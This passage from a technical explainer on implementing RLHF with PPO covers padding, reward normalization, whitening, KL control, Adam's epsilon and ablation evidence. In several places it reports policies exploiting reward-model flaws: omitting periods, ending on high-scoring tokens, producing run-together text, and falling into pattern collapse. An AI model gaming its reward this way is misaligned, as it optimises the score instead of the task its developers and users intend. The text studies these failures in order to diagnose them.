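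Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 0.7$, the policy samples them 77%, 18% and 4% of the time. If the training code doesn't divide the logits by $T$, it computes probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The KL estimate then combines tokens sampled from one distribution with probabilities from another, the same error that caused the negative estimates in the previous section. In the informal test, Hugging Face found that the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse without the scaling.

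Padding can cause a similar error. Prompts in a batch have different lengths, so the program extends the short ones to a fixed length with padding tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text. If the program counts padding tokens when it numbers the positions, the same sentence gets different probabilities depending on how much padding was added.

The three-token response from the first section shows the correction. With two padding tokens after the prompt "usually", the positions are:

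| | "usually" | padding | padding | comma | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI's code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The code also stops real tokens from attending to the padding. The index for each position is the number of real tokens before it.

The team had to pad on the left and pass in the corrected positions to get the same logits from Hugging Face's transformers library. The results then agreed with OpenAI's to within about 0.0001. During generation, they had to leave the positions out because the library's generation function corrects them itself. According to a comment in their code, generation collapsed when they passed them in as well.

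They also gave padding its own token. Many programmers reuse the EOS token for padding, but a program that identifies padding by its token would then ignore real EOS tokens too. The 2019 code always samples the full number of tokens, even after an EOS token, although OpenAI's later summarization code stops at EOS.

### Reward normalization and the score of −1

Because the reward model's loss leaves the zero point of its scores arbitrary, Ziegler and colleagues normalized them to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. The code does this with a gain $g$ and a bias $b$:

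$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores $r$. If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then $g = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, and a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The paper doesn't mention that the code runs this procedure both before and after training the reward model. The first run presumably gives training a known starting scale. The second is necessary if the final scores are to have variance 1, since training changes their spread.

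The scale of the reward model's scores matters because the KL penalty is subtracted from them. Doubling every score has the same effect on the balance between score and penalty as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ copied from another project means little unless you know the scale of that project's scores.

It also explains the fixed score of −1. In the style tasks, a well-formed continuation has a period from token 16 to token 24. The code looks for the first period in that range, replaces everything after it with padding and runs the reward model on what remains. If there is none, the code overwrites the score with −1. Labelers had only seen continuations with a period in the right place, so the reward model's scores for other continuations would be unreliable.

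After normalization, −1 is one standard deviation below the original model's average score, so the penalty is mild. If the scores follow a bell curve, 16% of that model's responses score even lower, and a response that would score −2 gains a point by leaving out its period. The penalty becomes more effective as the policy improves, because a typical response then loses more by leaving out its period.

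### Whitening

Whitening rescales a batch of numbers to unit variance. Ziegler and colleagues' paper doesn't mention it, but their code applies it twice in every minibatch, first to the token rewards and then to the advantages. This short PyTorch function is equivalent to OpenAI's:

```python
def whiten(x, shift_mean=True):
    mean = x.mean()
    std = (x.var(unbiased=False) + 1e-8).sqrt()
    y = (x - mean) / std
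    return y if shift_mean else y + mean
```

The whitening function returns values with mean 0 when `shift_mean=True` and adds the original mean back when `shift_mean=False`. Hugging Face's explanation reverses the two settings, though its code is correct. OpenAI's program whitens advantages with `shift_mean=True` and rewards with `shift_mean=False`.

The advantages in the three-token example were 0.255, 0.111 and 0.005. If those tokens were the whole minibatch, whitening would turn them into 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16. All three tokens did better than the critic predicted, but the update would now raise the probability of the comma and lower that of the other two. Whitened advantages are relative to the rest of the minibatch, and their typical size doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so one learning rate is usable across tasks.

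For rewards, restoring the mean keeps the minibatch's total reward unchanged, but whitening still changes how that total is divided among tokens. Suppose that every response has 24 tokens and a score of 1, with no KL penalty yet. Before whitening, the last token's reward is 1 and the others are 0. Afterwards, the last token's reward is 4.84 and each of the others is −0.17. The rewards in each response still add up to 1, but every token before the last now has a small negative reward that comes from neither the reward model nor the KL penalty.

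Setting `unbiased=False` makes PyTorch divide by $n$ when it computes a variance, as TensorFlow does, instead of by its default $n-1$. On nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, whitening with the mean restored gives values from 0.05 to 3.15 with TensorFlow's rule and from 0.14 to 3.06 with PyTorch's default. The difference hardly matters in real training. A batch of 1,024 responses with 24 tokens each has 24,576 values, and the two rules then differ by about 0.002%.

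### The critic's first predictions and value clipping

In the 2019 code, the weights and bias of the critic's output layer start at zero. The critic therefore initially predicts 0 for every token, and the first advantages come entirely from the rewards. With a score of 0.4, no KL penalty and $\lambda = 0.95$, the three tokens would start with advantages of 0.361, 0.380 and 0.400 before any whitening. A randomly initialized layer would add noise to these numbers. OpenAI later initialized InstructGPT's critic from the reward model, so the zero start doesn't apply to that design.

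The reward model's output layer starts from random weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the model. OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper has $1/(d+1)$, without the square root. Huang, Liu and von Werra report this as a typo, but it may be the variance, which is what people usually give when they write a normal distribution.

Value clipping limits how far the critic can move on one batch. Ziegler and colleagues wrote only that they used the "PPO2" version of PPO with default values, and a reader had to know that this version clips the critic as well as the policy. The critic's loss for one token is

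$$\tfrac12\max\Big[\big(V - \hat G\big)^2,\;\big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon_v,\,V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon_v) - \hat G\big)^2\Big]$$

where $V$ is the new prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction made during the rollout, $\hat G$ is the target and $\epsilon_v$ is the clipping range. Suppose that $V_{\text{old}} = 0.3$, $\hat G = 1$ and $\epsilon_v = 0.2$. Once the prediction passes 0.5, the second term is larger and no longer changes with $V$, so its gradient is zero and the critic stops learning from that token until the next batch. If the prediction has moved the wrong way, say to −0.1, the first term is larger and pulls it back.

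The target differs slightly from the formula in the first section. The code uses $\hat G_t = \hat A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, with the advantage before whitening. This equals the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onwards only when $\lambda = 1$. In the three-token example, without reward whitening, the first token's target is 0.355, while the rewards add up to 0.361.

### The adaptive KL controller

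With a fixed KL coefficient, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, so they were hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t)$$

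Here $t$ counts batches, $\text{KL}_t$ is the measured divergence between the policy and the reference model, and $K_\beta = 0.1$. In the code, $K_\beta$ is the number of responses in the batch divided by a "horizon" of 10,000. The paper's batch size for style tasks is 1,024 responses, which makes $K_\beta$ 0.1024, close to the published 0.1.

The code starts at $\beta = 0.15$ with a target of 6. If the measured KL is 9, the relative error is $9/6 - 1 = 0.5$, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The new coefficient is

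$$\beta = 0.15 \times (1 + 0.1024 \times 0.2) \approx 0.1531$$

At a KL of 6.6, the error would be 0.1, within the limit, and $\beta$ would rise to 0.1515. Because the clip caps each change at about 2%, doubling $\beta$ takes 35 batches, so the controller can correct a slow drift in KL but can't stop a sudden jump.

The Hugging Face text describes the KL divergence as between the current and previous policies, but the 2019 paper defines it against the reference model. The paper used a KL target of 6 for the descriptive task and 10 for sentiment, while the reproduction used 6 for both.

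Later results with the controller were mixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposed an alternative to PPO, tested PPO with and without adaptive control on a model with 125 million parameters. With the controller, starting from $\beta = 0.05$, the reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the growing KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but ended much further from the initial model. The test covered only one small model, and a controller that reacts late would produce the same pattern.

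RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* traces the adaptive KL controller to the 2017 PPO paper, which doubled or halved the penalty coefficient to keep the KL near a target. Developers have since mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the KL term, and TRL removed its adaptive controller after version 0.11.4. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library documents an adaptive controller and credits the 2019 paper and code.

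### Adam's epsilon

Even with all these details in place, using PyTorch's standard Adam made the rebuilt program's first updates much larger than OpenAI's. PyTorch adds a small constant at a different point in the calculation than the library OpenAI used.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m_t$ of its gradient and $v_t$ of its squared gradient. Both start at zero, so early on they are too small, and Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$. (These two constants have nothing to do with the KL coefficient, and $t$ now counts optimizer steps.) PyTorch corrects both averages first and then adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

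$$\Delta\theta_{\text{PyTorch}} = -\alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. TensorFlow puts the corrections into the learning rate and adds its constant $\hat\varepsilon$ to the uncorrected average:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{TensorFlow}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \hat\varepsilon}$$

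To compare them, multiply the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{PyTorch}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

The formulas are now identical except for the last term. They agree if $\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, but users set a fixed number in both libraries. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the factor at step 1 is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.0316$. If a programmer copies $10^{-5}$ from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the effective constant at step 1 is about $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$, 32 times smaller. It is still 3.2 times smaller at step 100 and about 1.3 times smaller at step 1,000.

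A smaller constant in the denominator means a larger step, above all for parameters with small gradients. At step 1 the averages are $m_1 = (1-\beta_1)g$ and $v_1 = (1-\beta_2)g^2$ for a gradient $g$, and the size of the step as a fraction of the learning rate is $|g|/(|g| + 10^{-5})$ in PyTorch and $|g|/(|g| + 3.16\times10^{-4})$ in TensorFlow:

| Gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow | PyTorch's step is larger by |
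|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.990 | 0.760 | 1.3 times |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.909 | 0.240 | 3.8 times |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.500 | 0.031 | 16 times |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.091 | 0.003 | 29 times |

PPO's clipping can't catch this at the first gradient step on a batch, because every probability ratio is still 1.

Hugging Face measured the effect with the saved data from OpenAI's run. After two epochs the three versions compared as follows:

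| Metric | OpenAI's code | Rebuilt, PyTorch's Adam | Rebuilt, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Fraction of tokens clipped | 0.0046 | 0.020 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far in KL, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many tokens. Changing only the optimizer removed nearly all of the difference, so this is the study's best-supported finding, but it covers only the very start of training. On the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the two optimizers ended with roughly similar performance.

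The effect was larger on GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. With PyTorch's Adam, both the KL and the reward model's score spiked early in training, especially on the sentiment task, where one random seed produced a KL of 17.5 against a target of 6. The team doesn't explain why size matters. Individual gradients may be smaller in a larger model, and the two formulas differ most when gradients are small.

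They also suggest that the aggressive updates might explain the negative KL estimates many users see. That seems less likely, because large steps don't bias the estimate.

Both formulas are in the original Adam paper, PyTorch's as the main algorithm and TensorFlow's as a more efficient variant, so neither library has a bug. A learning-rate warmup like InstructGPT's shrinks the steps on which the two versions differ most, but the Hugging Face team didn't report testing whether it removes the problem.

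### The summarization results that did not come back

The team did not reproduce the 2019 paper's summarization results. One training run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, with the GPUs only around 30% busy. The reward went up, but the policy did not become the "smart copier" that Ziegler and colleagues had described, which skips the opening of a post and copies whole sentences from the rest. The 2019 model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts.

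The ICLR 2024 version of the study includes three of the failed summaries. One summarizes a long post about pregnancy and family by repeating "We're dating now". Hugging Face lists a score of 2.09 for it, a KL of 19.45 and a total reward of 1.50. The penalty was therefore 0.59, which implies a $\beta$ of 0.03, the value in the 2019 paper. The coefficient was correct, but the reward model still scored a useless summary about two points above an average one, far more than the penalty subtracted. Another summary is a sensible sentence about a playing card, followed by the end-of-text marker and an unrelated news item about a family in jail, because the program kept sampling after the summary had ended.

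A missing implementation detail may not have caused the failure. The copying models in the 2019 paper had 774 million parameters, and OpenAI kept collecting human comparisons during training. The public code supports neither models that large nor continued collection. In the paper's test on TL;DR, labelers preferred the model trained with continuing comparisons to the one trained without them 64% of the time.

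## What did it take to reproduce OpenAI's summarization result?

Five months after publishing the list of details from OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang tried summarization again with a larger team. This time they chose OpenAI's 2020 work, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which was an easier target. OpenAI had released 64,832 human comparisons from it, collected in large batches, so a reproduction didn't need labelers during training. The release also included a trained 1.3-billion-parameter (1.3B) model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it.

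In March 2024, researchers at Hugging Face and several other institutions published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. It lists 25 details and reproduces the main trend of OpenAI's 2020 work, in which larger models' summaries beat human-written ones more often. The researchers chose summarization over chat because summaries are short, so runs are faster, and because bad summaries are easy to recognise.

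| | OpenAI, 2020 | Hugging Face, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3 style, 1.3B and 6.7B | Pythia (an open model family), 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Learning rate for PPO | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ (1.3B), $7\times10^{-6}$ (6.7B) | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Learning rate for SFT and reward model | Best of at least seven values | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Random seeds | Best of 3 to 10 reward models | Four for every model size, all reported |
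| Longest summary | 48 tokens | 53 tokens (same text, different tokenizer) |
| PPO episodes | 1 million | 1 million |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Judge | Human labelers | GPT-3.5 |

The study used one learning rate for everything, which made it easier to repeat, and reported results for every seed, including failed runs. With 512 responses per batch and four passes over each batch, a million episodes take about 7,800 gradient steps.

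The team had to guess some of the remaining details. They assumed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 SFT posts for PPO, which would mean 8.6 passes over them. OpenAI had actually used a larger set of about 288,000 posts, since PPO needs no reference summaries, so its policy saw each post fewer than four times. The team still reproduced the trend despite this difference.

### Learning where a summary ends

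The prompt contains a Reddit post and ends with "TL;DR:", with no space after the colon. Each summary begins with the space instead, because the tokenizer usually joins a space to the word that follows it. If a prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the program removes the post's last paragraph, so the text never breaks off mid-sentence. One prompt of 519 tokens shrank to 449 this way.

Every summary in the SFT data ends with an EOS token, followed by padding up to a fixed length. The loss excludes this padding. If padding and EOS share a token, the loss also excludes the real EOS token, so the model isn't trained on when to stop. Hugging Face warns that such a model often keeps writing after its summary is complete. The team used a separate padding token, and its final models always learned to end their summaries.

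### Finding the score

The reward model outputs a number after every token of a summary, but its training loss uses only the number after the EOS token. The study prints the outputs of a 1B reward model for a summary that ends "leave me alone?":

| Token | Output after this token |
|---|---|
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| "?" | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

This summary's score is 0.65. The other numbers come from the same output layer, but training never fitted them to human preferences. In every example the team looked at, almost all the numbers before the EOS token were negative.

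To find the score, the program looks for the first padding token and goes back one place. This step also fails if padding and EOS share a token, because the first match is then the EOS token itself, so the program goes back to the question mark and returns 0.24.

Whether padding goes on the left or the right matters less, as long as the program also adjusts the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore. Reward model training pads on the right, while generation needs prompts padded on the left. The 6.9B reward model's average score differed by only 0.0005 between left and right padding.

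After training the reward model, the team shifted its output layer's bias so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average, as OpenAI had done. Adding a constant to every score makes little difference to PPO by itself, because the critic learns to predict it. But it matters a great deal when the program also uses a fixed score that doesn't come from the reward model. Suppose human-written summaries averaged −5 before the shift and the program gave −1 to every unfinished response. Without the shift, an unfinished response would score four points more than the average human-written summary, and PPO would teach the policy not to stop.

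The zero point does vary between reward models. On the validation comparisons, the average score was 2.1 for the 1B models, 0.9 for the 2.8B models and 4.8 for the 6.9B models, with large differences between seeds. (These figures are presumably from before the shift.)

### A response that never ends

OpenAI's released model always ended its summaries within 48 tokens. The team inferred that OpenAI achieved this with a rule they call the "EOS trick", which replaces a response's score with −1 if it contains no EOS token. The 2019 code has a similar rule for continuations without a period, but the team only suspects that OpenAI used the same value in 2020.

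The rule is needed for responses that reach the 53-token limit without an EOS token. The policy always samples 53 tokens, and the program then replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding. If there is no EOS token, the response stays unchanged. The score lookup then finds no padding, so it uses the output after the last token, which is an ordinary word or punctuation mark.

Without the −1 rule, PPO would treat that number as the quality of the summary. In the example above, a response that broke off after "alone" would get −1.83, while one that broke off after the question mark would get 0.24, slightly more than the average human-written summary. PPO would then raise the probability of responses that reach the limit on a question mark, and the critic would learn to predict a high score for them. The policy could raise its reward by choosing a higher-scoring last token without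 improving the summary.

Most of these numbers are well below −1, though, so the rule often makes the penalty for an unfinished response milder. But it also prevents the policy from getting a higher reward by finding the exceptions.

Whether −1 is a low enough score for an unfinished response depends on how good the policy already is. In one example from the study, a 6.9B reward model gave −3.4 to a summary from the 1B SFT model and 2.9 to one from the 1B PPO model. An unfinished response would score almost four points below the PPO summary but more than two points above the SFT summary. Early in training, the rule may therefore reward the unfinished responses it is meant to discourage. This probably does little harm, because an SFT model that has learned to stop produces few unfinished responses for PPO to reinforce.

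If the SFT model hasn't learned to stop, the two mistakes combine. Almost every response then gets −1, so the score no longer distinguishes good summaries from bad ones, and PPO has little to learn from except the KL penalty. The study includes no run without the EOS rule, so the only support for the rule is this reasoning and the behavior of OpenAI's model.

### Dropout and the critic's first predictions

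Dropout switches off a random part of a network on each training pass, which helps prevent overfitting in ordinary supervised training. In PPO, it makes two passes over the same response give different log probabilities even if the parameters haven't changed, so the probability ratio doesn't start at 1. Hugging Face disabled dropout in PPO for this reason, and in SFT and reward model training for consistency.

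*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open project for training chat models after pretraining, adopted the same rule. It warns that dropout could push every ratio past the clipping limit and leave no gradient. This slightly overstates the problem, because the clip is one-sided and some tokens would still produce updates, though of the wrong size.

Dropout can also make the KL estimate negative. At the start of PPO, the policy and the reference model are the same distribution $\pi$. Suppose that the program samples without dropout but computes the policy's log probabilities with it, which gives a slightly different distribution $\pi_{\text{drop}}$. On average, the KL estimate for a token is then

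$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{drop}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{drop}}) \le 0$$

The true divergence is zero, but the policy gets a small bonus on every token before training has changed anything.

The team initialized the critic from the reward model, as OpenAI had. They argue that this improves the first policy updates and reduces the policy's drift, citing earlier work by one of the team. The table of outputs shows that the critic's initial predictions would be far from perfect. A critic copied from that reward model would predict −1.83 after "alone" and 0.24 after the question mark, so the question mark would get a TD error of 2.07. The EOS token would get 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41. Most of the credit would go to the question mark because of two reward model outputs that training had never fitted.

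Later tests still favour initializing the critic from the reward model. In experiments on school mathematics problems, *Tulu 3* compared this with initializing the critic from the language model that PPO was about to train. Starting from the reward model gave the best score on those problems and higher averages across other benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes projects that instead add a random output layer to the SFT model, and a few that start the critic from a re-initialized language model, which takes longer to converge.

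*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that a critic started from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps to let the critic catch up gave significantly worse results than training both from the beginning. The paper's solution is a reward model that also gives meaningful scores to unfinished responses, so that the critic's predictions are usable from the start.

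### The trend came back

All three stages improved with model size. Larger SFT models wrote summaries that overlapped more with the human references. The reward models predicted human choices in the validation data 62.8% of the time at 1B, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. Accuracy rose by about 2.2 points with each doubling in size, close to the 1.8 points in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Accuracy was lower on the validation data than on the training data, partly because the validation comparisons cover 241 pairings of summary writers, whether models or people, compared with 47 in training.

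GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B PPO model to the human references nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. In OpenAI's original work, human labelers preferred the 1.3B model to the references 61% of the time, and the 6.7B model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. We can't conclude from the 80% figure that the 6.9B model is better than OpenAI's 6.7B model, because the judges were different and the figure isn't corrected for length.

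PPO made the summaries longer, and the PPO models' win rate rose with summary length, either because longer summaries were better or because GPT-3.5, the judge, was biased toward them. The team therefore compared summaries of similar length, and PPO still beat SFT at every length. OpenAI had found much the same with human judges. In that work, length explained about a third of the gap between PPO and SFT at 6.7B parameters.

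### Two 1B runs that failed with the same code

Two of the four 1B runs ended far from the reference model, with KLs of about 50 and 85. Both got a higher total reward than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. One policy had started running its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

With $\beta = 0.05$, a KL of 50 subtracts 2.5 points from the reward and a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25. The reward model scored the strange text so much too high that the policy's total reward still rose after these penalties. In a summary of at most 53 tokens, a KL of 85 means at least 1.6 per token, so the policy typically made its chosen tokens about five times as likely as the reference model did.

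These runs used the same code and settings as the successful ones, so a missing implementation detail can't explain why they failed. The learning rate also seems unlikely to have been too high for the smallest model, since OpenAI used one five times as high for its 1.3B policy.

The 1B reward model is the more likely cause. Hugging Face checked how often each reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better. Agreement was 76.7% at 6.9B and 72.6% at 2.8B, but only about 37% at 1B, which is below chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 1B model's 62.8% accuracy on human choices, unless GPT-3.5 and the labelers often disagreed. A weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, because two of the four 1B runs didn't fail in this way. It may have had flaws that the policy learned to exploit only with some random seeds.

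### Reward whitening and DPO's implicit reward

The team always whitened advantages. The 2019 code also whitened rewards, but the team treated that step as optional and ran PPO with and without it. With whitened rewards, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so reward whitening seems to have affected the length of the summaries more than their quality.

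One possible reason, which the team doesn't give, is that when scores are positive, whitening puts a small deduction on every token before the last, as in the earlier example with 24 tokens. With 53 tokens, a score of 2 and no KL penalty, the deduction is 0.10 per token, so a summary that stopped 30 tokens earlier would avoid about 3 points of deductions. When scores are negative, extra tokens earn a small bonus instead, so the pressure towards short summaries would begin only once the policy's scores rise above zero, the average for human summaries.

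The study also compared its reward models with the reward that a DPO policy implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The team trained DPO on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO gives a response a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the SFT model. This implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately than the reward models did, at all three model sizes and across all four seeds.

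The paper suggests several causes for the accuracy gap between DPO and the reward model. A reward model's loss applies to one output at the EOS token, while DPO's applies to every token and includes $\beta$. DPO may also be harder to optimise. A reward model can separate two responses by one point with a small change to its output layer. With $\beta = 0.05$, DPO must change the log probability of one response relative to the other by 20, which multiplies their probability ratio by about 485 million. Spread over 50 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token. But accuracy only requires the better response to score higher by any amount, so the size of the change can't fully explain the gap.

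The result is consistent, but it covers only one $\beta$ and one learning rate, neither chosen for DPO. It also measures how well DPO ranks existing summaries, and a model can write good summaries without ranking other people's especially well.

### From 53 tokens to chat

Several of the details apply to responses of any length. A chat model also has to learn when to stop, its reward model's score also comes from one particular token, and dropout still disturbs the probability ratio. The settings transfer less well to long responses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, little of the final score reaches the first token of a long response, as the previous sections showed, and the KL penalty has a similar problem.

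If each token contributes an average KL of 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the reward of a 53-token summary by about 0.27 points and that of a 1,000-token answer by 5. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to training models that reason at length. *VinePPO* (2024), which trained models on reasoning tasks, settled on a coefficient of 0.0001, five hundred times smaller than the one for summarization. It kept other parts of the recipe, and lists disabled dropout, normalized advantages and a reward only at the final token among the most effective details in its experiments.

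*Tulu 3* provides the largest test, using five details from Huang's work: a critic initialized from a reward model, no dropout, reshuffled prompts on each pass, whitened advantages, and a penalty for responses without an EOS token. It changed the penalty from −1 to −10, so an unfinished response is much less likely to score better than a poor but finished one. This version of PPO ran on models of up to 405 billion parameters, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of correct answers on school mathematics problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the score on a test of following precise instructions from 81.1 to 82.4.

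Those gains came from rewards that a program could check, such as whether the final number was right, so the runs didn't depend on a learned reward model, the weakest part of training a chat model. A separate set of runs came closer to ordinary chat training, with a general reward model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and averaged slightly below DPO on benchmarks. The details therefore seem to work for more than short summaries, but neither experiment shows how much each detail contributes.

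Checking answers with a program also didn't prevent overoptimization. When the Tülu team lowered $\beta$ in the runs on mathematics problems, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score on other benchmarks usually fell, sometimes sharply.

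## Which stabilising tricks hold up when tested?

Researchers measure what one detail contributes by training the same model with and without it, an experiment called an ablation. Ablations take a lot of compute for language models, so much of the evidence on PPO comes from simulated robots, whose policies are small enough that researchers can train thousands of them.

### Evidence from simulated robots

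Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared PPO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older algorithm that PPO simplified. TRPO directly limits the KL divergence between one policy and the next, while PPO clips the probability ratio. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher scores. But OpenAI's PPO program also contained nine optimizations that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as reward scaling and a learning rate that falls during training. The TRPO program had none of them. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained both algorithms with and without these extras, using at least 80 agents for each average:

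| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The extra tricks raised PPO's scores by 17% to 20%. Without them, PPO did slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d. When both algorithms used them, TRPO clearly beat PPO on Humanoid. PPO with the extra tricks but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no extra tricks on all three robots.

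The team reasonably concluded that clipping often matters no more than the extras. Still, removing clipping lowered performance on Walker2d by 13%, even though the team had searched for the best combination of extras for the version without clipping and used a standard set for ordinary PPO.

Because of limited compute, "Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" reports a full ablation for only four of the nine extras, with all 16 combinations trained on two simulated robots. Reward scaling, lowering the learning rate during training and the network's initialization each made a significant difference. The paper doesn't list value clipping, the fourth extra, among those that did.

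In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested more than 50 choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied related choices together at random, because changing one at a time can mislead. For instance, the best learning rate may depend on the batch size. For each setting, they looked at the 95th percentile of the scores, which estimates how well the setting does after about 20 attempts at tuning the others.

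The initial policy had a surprisingly large effect. Smaller weights in its last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Value clipping reduced performance at every threshold, and normalizing advantages in each minibatch had little effect. Changing Adam's epsilon made no difference, although it did in Hugging Face's rebuild of OpenAI's 2019 code. KL penalties and entropy bonuses helped on only one of the five robots.

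The result for KL penalties probably doesn't carry over to language models. A simulator's reward is exact, so the policy can't exploit the errors of a reward model. One of the penalties also measured the distance to a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about how to walk, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures the distance to an SFT model that already writes fluent answers. The finding about initial weights doesn't carry over either, since PPO on a language model starts from a trained policy.

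### Pattern collapse in a 7B chat model

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tested many of these tricks on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They started from a version of LLaMA with extra Chinese training, fine-tuned it on a million instructions, and ran PPO on about 20,000 ordinary requests and 8,000 harmful ones. For most of the ablations, they used a random subset of their Chinese data and stopped training once they had seen enough to compare the methods.

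With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the losses stabilised, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The policy had learned fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, which the team calls pattern collapse. The scores also developed a long tail, with some responses scoring far higher than any from the SFT model.

Part of the problem lay in the reward model. When the team examined the model's worst mistakes on Chinese test data, they found it had given higher scores to longer answers with invented facts. Accuracy also didn't predict how well a reward model would work in PPO. The reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step version.

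Zheng and colleagues recommend watching three other quantities: the KL divergence from the SFT model, the length of the responses, and their perplexity. Perplexity measures how unsure the policy is of its own tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

If the policy gives every token of a response a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4, and at 50% it is 2. A collapsed policy gives its stock phrases high probability, so its perplexity falls, while length and KL rise. These three measures don't depend on the reward model's score, so errors in the score can't hide the collapse.

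These metrics are useful as warning signs, but they can't rank two models of similar quality. Length and perplexity also changed similarly early in training under every method the team tried, which they suspect reflects a bias in the reward model. A moderate increase in length therefore doesn't prove that the policy has collapsed.

### Ablations of rewards, constraints and starting points

The first group of ablations changed the scores before PPO used them. Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum of past rewards. It had helped in Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, but here the training curves looked the same with and without it. This is probably because whitening the advantages later cancels the effect of dividing every reward by the same number, provided that the critic has adapted to the new scale. In the robot experiments, the critic started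 with random weights and had to learn that scale from scratch.

Clipping the rewards had a clearer effect. The team normalized the scores with their mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then cut off the extremes:

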